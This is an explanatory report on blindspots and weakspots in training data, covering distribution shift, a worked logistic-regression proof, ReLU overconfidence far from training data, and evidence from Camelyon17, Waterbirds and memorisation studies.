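# Blindspots and weakspots in training data: how missing and scarce examples degrade deployed deep learning models

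## How a model's accuracy depends on the examples it was trained on

A blindspot in training data is a kind of input that turns up when a model is in use but has no example in the data the model learned from. A weakspot is a kind of input that has examples there, but too few for the model to handle it reliably. Deep learning uses neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Blindspots and weakspots arise because a network learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and no set of examples covers everything. A network that reads X-rays accurately in its developers' tests can still do badly on certain X-rays in a hospital, and one common reason is that the training data had few or none like them.

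A company might train a car's camera-based pedestrian detector on street images collected in a mild climate and mostly by day, with thousands of clear daytime images, a few taken at night and none with snow. If it then sells the car in a country with long winters, night is likely to be a weakspot and snow is a blindspot. Real datasets have similar gaps. BDD100K, a large public set of driving images, has only a few images of falling snow and none of snow-covered roads, according to *SnowyLane* (2025), a paper on lane detection in winter.

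### Training lowers an average

In supervised learning each training example is a pair: an input x, such as an image, and a label y, the right answer for it. The model f turns x into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ gives a number for how bad that prediction is. Training adjusts the model in small steps so as to lower the average loss over all n examples:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

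Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that it is a substitute for the expected loss over the whole population of inputs and labels, which developers want to lower but can't compute because nobody can collect the whole population.

A small group of examples has little effect on the average loss. A group here is a set of inputs of one kind, such as night-time photographs or X-rays of women. Researchers also call it a subgroup, subpopulation or slice; Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives photos of vintage cars as an example. If 100 of the pedestrian detector's 10,000 training images show night scenes, they make up only 1% of the average, which can get very low while the loss on most night images stays high. None of the training images show snow, so whatever the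 detector does on a snowy street is a by-product of what it learned from other streets.

A model sometimes works well enough in conditions missing from its training images. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night scenes. They scored the detectors with mAP50, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. Relative to clear daytime scenes, the score for finding people fell by 1–11% in snow, depending on the detector, and by 35–49% at night. The training images included neither condition, so knowing that a condition is missing is not enough to predict how much accuracy will fall. However, the test images came from a different dataset, which may explain some of the drop.

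### Testing on data from the same source

The training distribution describes how likely different inputs and labels are to appear in the data developers collect. The deployment distribution describes how likely they are to appear when the model is in use. Supervised learning assumes that the two distributions match, as *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) points out, but nothing in the training procedure ensures that they do.

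The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. If developers collect driving data only in a city where it never snows, snowy streets are out of support, and another year of driving there will not add any. Night scenes are in support, so more driving will eventually add more of them. A rare kind of input can be in support but missing from the data by chance. It is still a blindspot, because the model has no examples of it to learn from.

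Developers usually evaluate a model on held-out data, meaning examples from the same collection that they kept out of training. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe a typical split of 1,000 loan records into 600 for training, 100 for validation (choosing between versions of the model) and 300 for the final test. Testing on held-out data can show that a model has memorised its training examples, but not that the collection lacks certain kinds of examples, because they are missing from all three parts.

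Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that built a roadside detector for self-driving cars and added images from a game engine to its training data. The detector did very well on test images from the engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned to recognise that texture. Dive into Deep Learning also mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the image. Its training set had no such pictures, which makes them a blindspot in the sense used here.

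### Overall accuracy as a weighted sum

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training and deployment distributions as two mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. Call a group's share of the training distribution α and its share of deployment β. A blindspot that comes from the way the data was collected has α = 0 and β above 0; a weakspot typically has a small α. If A is the model's accuracy on a group, and the k groups cover all inputs without overlapping, then accuracy in deployment is

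overall accuracy = β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + … + βₖAₖ

This is the law of total probability. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proves the case with two groups, one with enough training examples and one without.

Suppose the pedestrian detector is right on 95% of clear daytime images and 60% of night images, and that 99% of inputs are daytime. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 60% = 94.65%. If a delivery company then buys the cars and runs them in the evening, so that night images make up 20% of inputs, overall accuracy falls to 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%, even though the model has not changed. If winter then brings snow, on which the detector is right 40% of the time, overall accuracy falls again.

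| Deployment | Clear day (95% right) | Night (60% right) | Snow (40% right) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the training data | 99% | 1% | 0% | 94.65% |
| Evening deliveries | 80% | 20% | 0% | 88% |
| Evening deliveries in winter | 70% | 20% | 10% | 82.5% |

Accuracy on the night images also has little effect on the 94.65% total. If the detector got every one of them wrong, the total would still be 94.05%. A final test on 300 images with the original mix would include about three night scenes, too few to tell 60% accuracy from 90%. Many researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It is 60% in both of the first two rows of the table.

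The formula includes the deployment shares but not the training shares, which act indirectly by affecting how accurate the model becomes on each group. A change in the world can therefore lower the model's accuracy, and the developer can restore it only by changing the model or where people use it.

The arithmetic carries over from one deployment to another only if each group looks the same in both places, and night in a well-lit city centre looks different from night on a country road. The groups also depend on how someone chooses to split the data. Pal and colleagues used readings from body-worn motion sensors that covered 14 activities. They counted 44 kinds of reading when they also split by the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when they added the intensity of the movement. A finer split can reveal scarce kinds that a coarser one hides by averaging them with others.

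### Three routes to lower accuracy

A change in proportions can expose a weakspot. In the evening deliveries example, the detector had always performed poorly at night, but this began to matter when night deliveries became common.

New kinds of input can fall in a blindspot, as snow does in the pedestrian detector's first winter. The old test results give no warning of this because they contain no accuracy figure for snow.

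Accuracy can also be lower than developers expect without any distribution shift, because a finite sample misses some rare kinds of input. Suppose one kind of street scene makes up one input in 10,000, and the developers draw 10,000 training examples at random from the same distribution the model will face. The chance that they draw none of that kind is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. One such gap hardly matters, but if there are a thousand such kinds, together making up a tenth of all inputs, then on average about 368 of them will have no training example and about as many will have just one. The kinds with no example make up about 3.7% of the model's inputs. Pal and colleagues argue that deployments often have a long tail like this, and that a test for distribution shift can correctly report no shift while the model remains unreliable across the tail.

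Suresh and Guttag use the term representation bias for much the same problem. They define it as occurring when the development sample under-represents part of the population and the model then fails to generalise well to some of the people it is used on. They list three causes. Developers may have sampled the wrong population, for example by using data from Boston for a model in Indianapolis. They may have sampled the right population unevenly, as when medical records cover only the patients ill enough to come in for screening. The population may also contain small groups. Even with a perfect sample of adults aged 18 to 40, of whom about 5% are pregnant, the model will probably be less reliable for pregnant people because it has less data on them. Suresh and Guttag also give ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, as an example of uneven sampling. About 45% of its images come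 from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and an earlier study found that a classifier trained on it did worse on pictures of bridegrooms from Pakistan and India.

Distribution shift is the general name for any difference between the training and deployment distributions. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define it as a difference in the joint probabilities of inputs and labels, and textbooks distinguish three types:

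- Covariate shift changes which inputs turn up but leaves the right label for each input alone, as when a classifier learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons.
- Label shift changes how often each label occurs but not what inputs with that label look like, as when a disease becomes more common and its symptoms stay the same.
- Concept shift changes the right label itself, as with the names of soft drinks, which differ from one part of the United States to another.

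Covariate shift and label shift can both expose blindspots and weakspots. Concept shift is a separate problem, since a model trained on thousands of examples of an input may still fail on it because their labels no longer apply.

### How other authors use the two words

Neither "blindspot" nor "weakspot" has a settled meaning. In work on slice discovery, which means searching a model's results for groups where it does badly, a blindspot is any such group. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, define it as a coherent set of images on which a classifier performs significantly worse, whatever the cause. They also made blindspots on purpose by giving the training images in chosen groups the wrong labels. Those groups are not blindspots by the definitions at the start of this section, because the model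 did have examples of them to learn from, although the labels were wrong. The difference matters in practice. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, imagine a developer who learns that a model misses stop signs in snowy places and sends out cars to collect more snow images. Whether that is worth the money depends on why the model misses the signs, which the developer can't tell from low accuracy alone.

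*Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes Google's 2021 CATS4ML challenge, which invited people to find images that fool image classifiers. It uses "weak spots" for classes of examples that a model has trouble with because they are missing from the evaluation data. Gaps in evaluation data hide failures that gaps in training data help to cause, although a dataset without images of snow will usually lack them in both its training and evaluation parts. The organisers' slides, CATS4ML (2021), also use "AI blindspots" for cases where a model is confident and wrong.

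Some authors make nearly the same distinction as this report under other names. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) separates "low-data drift", where training examples of some kind are scarce, from "unseen data shift", where there are none, and treats the second as a special case of the first. Yang and colleagues call the two situations "attribute imbalance" and "attribute generalization". Pal and colleagues merge them and count any kind of input as blind if it has fewer examples than a chosen threshold.

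From here on, "blindspot" and "weakspot" both refer to the training data. A blindspot is a kind of input that has no training examples, whether or not the model does well on it. A weakspot is a kind of input that has some examples, but too few for the model to be reliable on it, so identifying one requires knowing how the model performs as well as what is in the data.

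## When the training data has no example of a kind (blindspots)

The pedestrian detector in the running example has no training images of snow, so training never corrects its mistakes on snowy streets. Whether it makes any mistakes there is a separate matter. The argument for worrying about blindspots goes in three steps:

1. Training changes a model only through its loss on the training inputs.
2. Many different functions have the same loss on those inputs and give different outputs elsewhere.
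3. The training data therefore can't determine which of these functions the model ends up computing, and its output in a blindspot depends on something else.

Step 1 follows from the formula for the average loss, which contains no other inputs. Step 2 holds for the same reason that infinitely many smooth curves can pass through the same ten points on a graph and still differ between and beyond them. Step 2 fails for a model that can compute only a few functions. For example, two points are enough to fix a straight line everywhere. But a modern network can compute a very large range of functions, depending on the values of its adjustable numbers, called weights.

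The "something else" in step 3 includes the network's starting weights, its architecture (how its calculations connect) and the training method, such as the order of the examples and when developers stop training. These may happen to produce a detector that works well in snow. The argument shows only that the data doesn't guarantee it.

### A proof for logistic regression

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved a version of this argument for logistic regression, a much simpler classifier than a neural network. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. With labels y of +1 or −1, and w·x for the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the loss on one example is

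log(1 + e^(−y(w·x)))

Training lowers the sum of these losses by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers that sum fastest.

The theorem has two conditions. All training inputs must lie in a subspace W with fewer dimensions than the space of possible inputs, as when every point in a three-dimensional room lies on one flat sheet. This stands for data that lacks some kind of variation. The loss must also have a minimum, which rules out data that a linear rule can sort perfectly, because ever larger weights would then keep lowering the loss. With a suitable step size, gradient descent converges to the weights

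ŵ = w* + (the part of the initial weights orthogonal to W)

where "orthogonal" means at right angles. The vector w* lies in W and depends only on the training data.

The gradient of the loss is a linear combination of training inputs, so every step adds a vector that lies in W. The part of the weights orthogonal to W therefore never changes. Within W, the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum, so the rest of the weights reach the same w* from any start. The orthogonal part adds nothing to w·x when x is in W, so the data alone determines the model's output for those inputs, but for an input outside W the output also depends on the initial weights.

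### A worked example with two features

Suppose a toy pedestrian detector receives two numbers about each image. The first, x₁, is 1 if the image contains an upright outline and −1 otherwise. The second, x₂, is the depth of snow in centimetres. There are eight training images, all with x₂ = 0. Of the four with an upright outline, three show a pedestrian and one shows a signpost. Of the four without an upright outline, three show an empty street and one shows a pedestrian crouching to tie a shoelace.

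The loss is lowest when the detector gives images with an outline a 75% probability of containing a pedestrian and gives the others 25%, which makes w₁ = ln 3, or about 1.10. Each image's contribution to the gradient for w₂ is a multiple of x₂, which is always 0, so the gradient is 0 at every step and w₂ keeps its initial value.

In winter, the detector encounters a pedestrian standing in 3 cm of snow. The total is now 1.10 + 3w₂, so whether the detector is right depends on the initial value of w₂.

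| Initial w₂ | Correct on training images | Probability of a pedestrian: outline, no snow | Outline, 3 cm of snow | Outline, 10 cm of snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 0 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| −0.5 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 40% | 2% |

All three detectors give the same output on every image without snow, so testing them on held-out data from the original collection cannot distinguish them. Any initial w₂ below about −0.37 makes the detector miss the pedestrian in 3 cm of snow. A high w₂ is no safer in general, because it would make the detector mistake a snowy signpost for a person.

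The training method can override the initial value. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With weight decay, w₂ would shrink towards 0 whatever its initial value, and the detector would learn to ignore snow. This is sensible if snow has nothing to do with whether a pedestrian is there, but it comes from the developers' choice of method rather than from the eight images.

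Deep networks are more complicated than the theorem's setting. Snow appears in the same pixels as everything else, not in an input feature of its own that stays at 0 in every training image. Training on white vans and cloudy skies therefore changes weights that the network also uses on snow. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat the theorem as an intuition and test it on deep networks, mainly by checking whether pre-training, which supplies different initial weights, helps with new kinds of input but not with familiar ones.

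### In-support and out-of-support shifts

To apply the idea to real datasets, they divide distribution shifts into two types. A shift is in-support if every input from the deployment distribution could reasonably have come from the training distribution, and out-of-support if at least one could not.

Suppose a classifier sorts photos of cats and dogs, and in its training distribution 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If these proportions are reversed in deployment, the shift is in-support, because the training data included indoor dogs and outdoor cats. Accuracy will probably still fall if the model relied on the background. If all the training photos were taken in daytime and the deployment photos at night, the shift is out-of-support, because the training data included no night photos.

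Every out-of-support shift therefore involves a blindspot, but an in-support shift exposes one only if the training sample missed some kind of input by chance.

The word "reasonably" leaves room for judgement, and real shifts usually include both in-support and out-of-support examples. When the shift is from photographs to sketches, for instance, a few sketches look almost like photographs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell the original images from the shifted ones. They used its output to estimate how likely each shifted image was under the original distribution, and split the shifted images into the two groups.

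Every input outside the subspace W is out of support, but an input can be out of support and still lie in W. Suppose the toy detector had a third feature for darkness, and its training images included snowy days and clear nights but no snowy nights. A snowy night would be out of support but still in W, because the training images would determine the weights for snow and darkness separately, and those weights would determine the output when both are present. New combinations of familiar features may therefore be less risky than new features, if the features affect the right answer in the same way together as they do apart.

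### Confidence far from the training data

A blindspot would do less harm if the model gave uncertain predictions there, because a car could slow down or a hospital could send the image to a doctor. But the toy detector gives confident predictions in its blindspot. In 10 cm of snow, one version gives a 99.8% probability that there is a pedestrian and another gives a 98% probability that there isn't, even though both learned from the same eight images.

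Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, almost always make high-confidence predictions on inputs far enough from their training data. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so it is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network computes one linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions, each with one such function.

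If all the numbers in an input are multiplied by a growing factor t, the input eventually stops crossing boundaries and stays in one region. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate as t grows. The class with the highest rate pulls further ahead, and because the network computes probabilities from the differences between scores, that class's probability approaches 100% unless another class ties for the highest rate. With two classes, the leading class gets 73% when the gap between their scores is 1, 99.3% when it is 5 and 99.995% when it is 10.

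*Exactness at Inference* (2026) illustrates the same mechanism with small ReLU networks fitted to the curve x² between −3 and 3. Adding training points in that interval moves the straight pieces of the network's function and improves the fit. Outside the interval, no points create another bend, so the outermost piece continues indefinitely. A line that leaves the curve at x = 3 with the curve's slope reaches 51 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100.

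The theorem has limited relevance to photographs because it requires inputs that can grow without bound, and pixel values have a maximum. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence can't become arbitrarily high on bounded inputs. Snow also doesn't simply scale up all the pixel values of a dry street. So the theorem doesn't prove that a detector will be confident in snow, but it does show that a ReLU network has no built-in tendency to become less confident as inputs get stranger.

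Researchers have tried to make networks less confident on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to give low confidence on such inputs, including at the point near each one where confidence was highest. This lowered confidence far from the data, while test error on the original task stayed about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that confidence in the original classes then can't grow without limit. Far from the data, ReLU networks with this change predict the extra class.

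Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs was still a problem in 2026. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes the usual remedy as training on stand-ins for these inputs, such as noise, corrupted images, blends of two classes or pictures from an unrelated dataset, and penalizing high confidence on them. Developers choose the stand-ins, so this works best for the kinds of unfamiliar input they thought of. Even when it works, users can see from the low confidence that the model may be wrong, but its answer is not corrected.

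### A hospital with no training examples

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with distribution shifts from real applications, includes a well-studied natural case. Its Camelyon17-WILDS dataset has about 450,000 small image patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to predict whether the centre of each patch contains tumour tissue. Half the patches in every part of the dataset show a tumour, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

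The training data consists of about 302,000 patches from three hospitals. Patches from a fourth hospital are for choosing between versions of the model, and patches from a fifth are for the final test. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most different from the rest. Earlier research had found that most of the variation between hospitals in such data comes from staining, the dyeing of tissue to make it visible under a microscope. The kind of input missing from the training data is therefore roughly tissue with the fifth hospital's colours.

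A standard image network was trained from scratch ten times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the examples. Its accuracy averaged 93.2% on held-out patches from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth.

Much of the drop in accuracy at the fifth hospital came from the lack of training examples, not from its patches being harder to classify. Koh and colleagues checked this by moving one of the hospital's ten slides into the training data and testing on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, recovering about half of the shortfall relative to the training hospitals.

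The ten runs also varied widely in accuracy at the fifth hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, although they all learned from the same data with the same settings. We would expect this from step 3 of the argument, but it is weak evidence on its own because the standard deviation on the training hospitals was 5.2 points. The comparison with the fourth hospital is stronger evidence, because the standard deviation there was only 3.1 points, and Koh and colleagues found that runs with similar accuracy at the fourth hospital could differ widely at the fifth. Some runs did well at every hospital, but the developers had no reliable way to identify them without data from the fifth.

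*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) shows how much the training method matters by comparing ordinary classifiers with generative ones on the same benchmark. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the image. A generative classifier learns what images with each label look like, then picks the label that best accounts for a given image. The paper's generative classifier was a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. To classify a patch, it adds noise, tries to remove that noise once with the label "tumour" and once with the label "no tumour", and chooses the label that gives the smaller error.

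| Training method | Accuracy, training hospitals | Accuracy, unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.2% | 78.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 88.1% | 65.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 90.5% | 66.3% |
| Generative classifier | 98.3% | 90.8% |

Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure give extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong. Li and colleagues trained all the models from scratch, with no pretraining on other data. The methods' scores differed by up to about 10 points on the training hospitals and 25 points on the unseen one.

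Li and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier can reach a low loss by using whatever separates the labels most easily, including quirks of staining, while a generative classifier has to model the whole image. The generative classifier was also more accurate on the training hospitals, so some of its lead reflects better accuracy overall, and they describe the results on this dataset as noisy. Even so, its accuracy fell by only 7.5 points at the unseen hospital, compared with 16.9 points for the ordinary classifier.

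Camelyon17 can't be used to estimate how often blindspots lower accuracy, because Koh and colleagues selected only datasets on which accuracy fell substantially. They list several others that they left out because it didn't, including object recognition across locations in the BDD100K driving images.

### Leaving groups out on purpose

A more direct way to test the claim "no examples, therefore failure" is to remove all examples of some kind from a dataset, train a model on the rest and test it on the missing kind. Rouhani and Tsotsos (2025), in *Effects of Biases in Geometric and Physics-Based Imaging Attributes on Classification Performance*, did this with computer-generated pictures of 837 types of LEGO brick. The model had to name the brick. These are the results for VGG16, an older but widely used image network:

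| Missing from the training data | Accuracy on kinds it had | Accuracy on the missing kind |
|---|---|---|
| Bricks lying on their side | 90% | 8% |
| A range of colours, mostly close to red | 82% | 33% |
| Nine of the 81 camera angles | 73% | 79% |

Leaving out bricks on their sides ruined accuracy, while leaving out some camera angles did no harm. The missing camera angles lay in the middle of the range, with training images on all sides of them, but a brick on its side shows a face that may not appear in any training image. Rouhani and Tsotsos also suspected that the many odd shapes in the collection helped, because slopes and curves show the network edges at many angles even when some camera angles are missing. They repeated the test with another network, YOLOv8, on plain rectangular bricks, which have only right angles. Accuracy was 99% at the camera angles in the training data and 66%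 at the missing ones. The harm from a missing kind seems to depend partly on what the remaining examples have in common with it.

Plumb and colleagues came across a stronger counterexample while trying to create models with known weaknesses, which they needed to evaluate methods for finding weaknesses. They trained the models to detect whether a simple synthetic image contained a square. The images also varied in other ways, such as the colour and texture of the shapes, the background, and whether there was a circle or some text. In each of 50 configurations, they chose one to three groups of images, each defined by five to seven features. For example, a group might contain images with a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text.

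They then removed every image in the chosen groups from the training data, expecting the models to do badly on those groups. It failed in all 50 configurations. The models' recall, the fraction of squares that they found, was not significantly worse on the missing groups than elsewhere. Wrong labels were much more effective:

| What Plumb and colleagues did to the chosen groups in training | Configurations in which the model became weak on them |
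|---|---|
| Removed all the images | 0 of 50 |
| Flipped each label with a 30% chance | 5 of 50 |
| Flipped each label with a 50% chance | 36 of 50 |
| Gave every image the wrong label | All |

These blindspots were more like the snowy night than the snow, because only the combination of features was missing. No training image showed an orange striped square on a speckled background next to text, but other images contained orange squares, striped squares, speckled backgrounds and text. The rule for the right answer was also the same for every image, so a model that learned to recognise squares from the remaining images would also recognise them in the missing ones. Models are less robust to wrong labels, because these add examples of a different rule, and a model can lower its training loss by learning it.

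The experiment made success fairly easy. Shapes on plain backgrounds are much simpler than X-rays or streets, and the networks reached 99% accuracy on ordinary images. Plumb and colleagues also started from networks pre-trained on other pictures. Their groups were narrow, since each was defined by five features with two equally likely values and so contained only one image in 32. That left many similar images in the training data. A detector trained without any images of snow would have none of these advantages.

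Still, 50 failures out of 50 are enough to show that a model need not do badly on a kind of input just because it has no examples of it. Without those examples, the model lacks the guarantee that comes from training on that kind of input, but it may still be accurate. In real datasets, accuracy on some groups also doesn't fall when their share of the training data drops to zero. A developer who finds a blindspot in a dataset therefore needs labelled test examples of the missing kind to learn whether the model fails on it.

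## When the training data has examples of a kind, but too few (weakspots)

The pedestrian detector has no training images of snow, but it has 100 of night scenes. Each night image adds to the training loss, so training pushes the detector towards getting night scenes right. At least five mechanisms can still make it do badly on new night scenes. They depend on different things, such as the number of rare examples, their share of the dataset and the size of the network.

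Much of the evidence comes from the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by placing birds from one photo collection onto backgrounds from another. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land.

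### Few examples give a noisy estimate

The average of n independent measurements is typically off by σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single measurement. Suppose the brightness of pedestrians at night varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 units. An average over 100 images will then be off by about 2 units, and an average over 10,000 images by about 0.2.

A neural network learns something far more complicated than an average, but chance still affects small groups more. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained a network on Waterbirds with weight decay strong enough to stop it from fitting the training images perfectly. Accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. They suggest estimating each group's gap in loss as C/√n, where C is a constant and n is the number of training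 images in the group. The largest group has 62 times as many images as the smallest, so this rule predicts a gap about 8 times as wide for the smallest group. The observed gap in accuracy was about 15 times as wide, although the rule is for loss.

The noise depends on the number of rare examples, not on their share of the dataset. A hundred night images are as noisy a sample in a dataset of 1,000 images as in one of a million. Examples from other groups can still help. People have much the same outline by day and by night, so the detector can learn part of what it needs from daytime images.

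### The average loss gives a small group little weight

Take a model with one adjustable number, θ, which it outputs for every input. The correct output is 0 for 99% of the training examples and 1 for the other 1%, and the loss is the squared error. The average loss is

0.99 × θ² + 0.01 × (θ − 1)²

Its slope is 1.98θ + 0.02(θ − 1), which is 0 when θ = 0.01, so training settles there. The loss is then 0.0001 on each majority example and 0.98 on each minority example, but the average is only 0.0099. A hundred times as much data in the same proportions would make no difference, because θ always settles at the minority's share.

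The model can't fit both groups here because θ can't be both 0 and 1. Suppose instead that the model can recognise minority inputs and adds a second number, φ, to its output for them. It can now get every example right with θ = 0 and φ = 1. The minority's share therefore no longer affects the final values of θ and φ, but it still affects how long training takes. If both numbers start at 0 and the step size is 0.5, gradient descent needs about 70 steps to halve the minority's error, because the minority contributes only 1% of the average loss.

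A small share therefore does lasting harm when something prevents the model from fitting every group. Du, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Deep Learning*, state the same condition: a model that can't fit all populations at once will fit the majority. Sagawa and colleagues created this situation on Waterbirds in two ways, by using very strong weight decay and by stopping training early:

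| How they trained the network | Average test accuracy | Worst group, training images | Worst group, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until it fitted the training data | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% |
| With very strong weight decay | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| For only a few passes through the data | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

In the second and third rows, the network did badly even on the worst group's training images. It could fit them, since it got 97.5% of them right under the same strong weight decay when it was trained to lower the worst group's loss instead of the average loss.

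The first row needs a different explanation, because that network got every training image right.

### Large networks can memorise rare examples

Modern networks often have more weights than training examples and can fit every example. The loss on every group is then close to 0, so a group's small share of the average loss hardly matters. But a network that fits a rare group's training examples may still do badly on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained a network to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The network was at least 99.9% accurate on the training images of every group, but 41.1% accurate on the test images of the worst group.

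A network can fit a rare example by memorising it, which means relying on details of that one image. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures how far a training method memorises the label of example i as

P(correct on i, with i in the training data) − P(correct on i, with i left out)

The probabilities are over the random parts of training, such as the initial weights. A value near 1 means the model gets the example right only because it trained on it.

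Feldman argues that the most accurate models have to memorise examples when the data has a long tail of rare kinds. In his theory, each class is a mixture of many distinct kinds, and a model can't predict a kind well until it has an example of it. A dataset of n examples will contain some kinds exactly once. If such a kind makes up about one in n of all inputs, memorising its only example raises accuracy by about 1/n. If the example is an outlier or has the wrong label, memorising it gains nothing, but a model can't tell the two cases apart from a single example. When the tail is long, kinds with a frequency near 1/n together make up a large part of all inputs, so a model loses a lot of accuracy unless it memorises all the lone examples, including the useless ones.

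Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error of any training method:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of lone examples that the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, and E is the average over kinds. τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that appears exactly once in n examples.

Feldman illustrates this with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples. The kinds follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses on these lone examples gets nine in ten of them wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 0.47 × 17% × 90%, or about 7 percentage points. Even the best possible model is wrong on about 15% of inputs, all of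 them in blindspots, because it gets every kind it has seen right.

The theory assumes that learning the label of one example helps a model with other inputs of the same kind, and that the rest of the data helps little with them. Real kinds overlap more than the theory assumes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, calls it unclear whether such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

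Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the predicted effects in real data. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Each network trained on a random 70% of the data, so they could compare the networks trained on a given example with those that weren't. Removing one example at a time and retraining would have taken millions of runs.

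Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of randomly chosen images. They also found 1,641 pairs of images in which training on a memorised image made the network much more likely to classify a particular test image correctly. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 each depended on a single training image.

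For CIFAR-100, they removed the training images in such pairs and trained new networks. Accuracy on the test images that depended on them fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, and that drop accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy, from 76.06% to 73.52%. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photos from the same series, which would seldom appear in an ordinary deployment. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of these showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photos.

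So memorising a rare example can help, but mainly with inputs that closely resemble it. A network may also memorise too much. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, assigned a random label to every training image and penalised the network if its internal representation of an image made that label predictable. This suppressed memorisation, and test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5% on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100. They suggest that memorisation is useful when the dataset has too few examples of many of its kinds.

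### Shortcuts fail on the examples that break them

The Waterbirds network had many other pictures of waterbirds, so it could have learned to recognise the birds themselves, even on land. But for most training images, the background was enough to predict the label. A link like this, which holds in the training data but may not hold in deployment, is called a spurious correlation, and a model that relies on one is using a shortcut.

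Li and colleagues, whose generative classifiers did well on the unseen hospital, explain how ordinary classifiers learn shortcuts. A network can use the background to fit most of the bird images confidently. The loss on those images is then close to 0, so they hardly affect the weights any more, and further training on them does little to teach the network the bird's shape. Images where the background is misleading still have a high loss, and the network memorises them. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorisation to a small fraction of the network's units. Interfering with those units greatly lowered accuracy on minority examples but had little effect on the majority.

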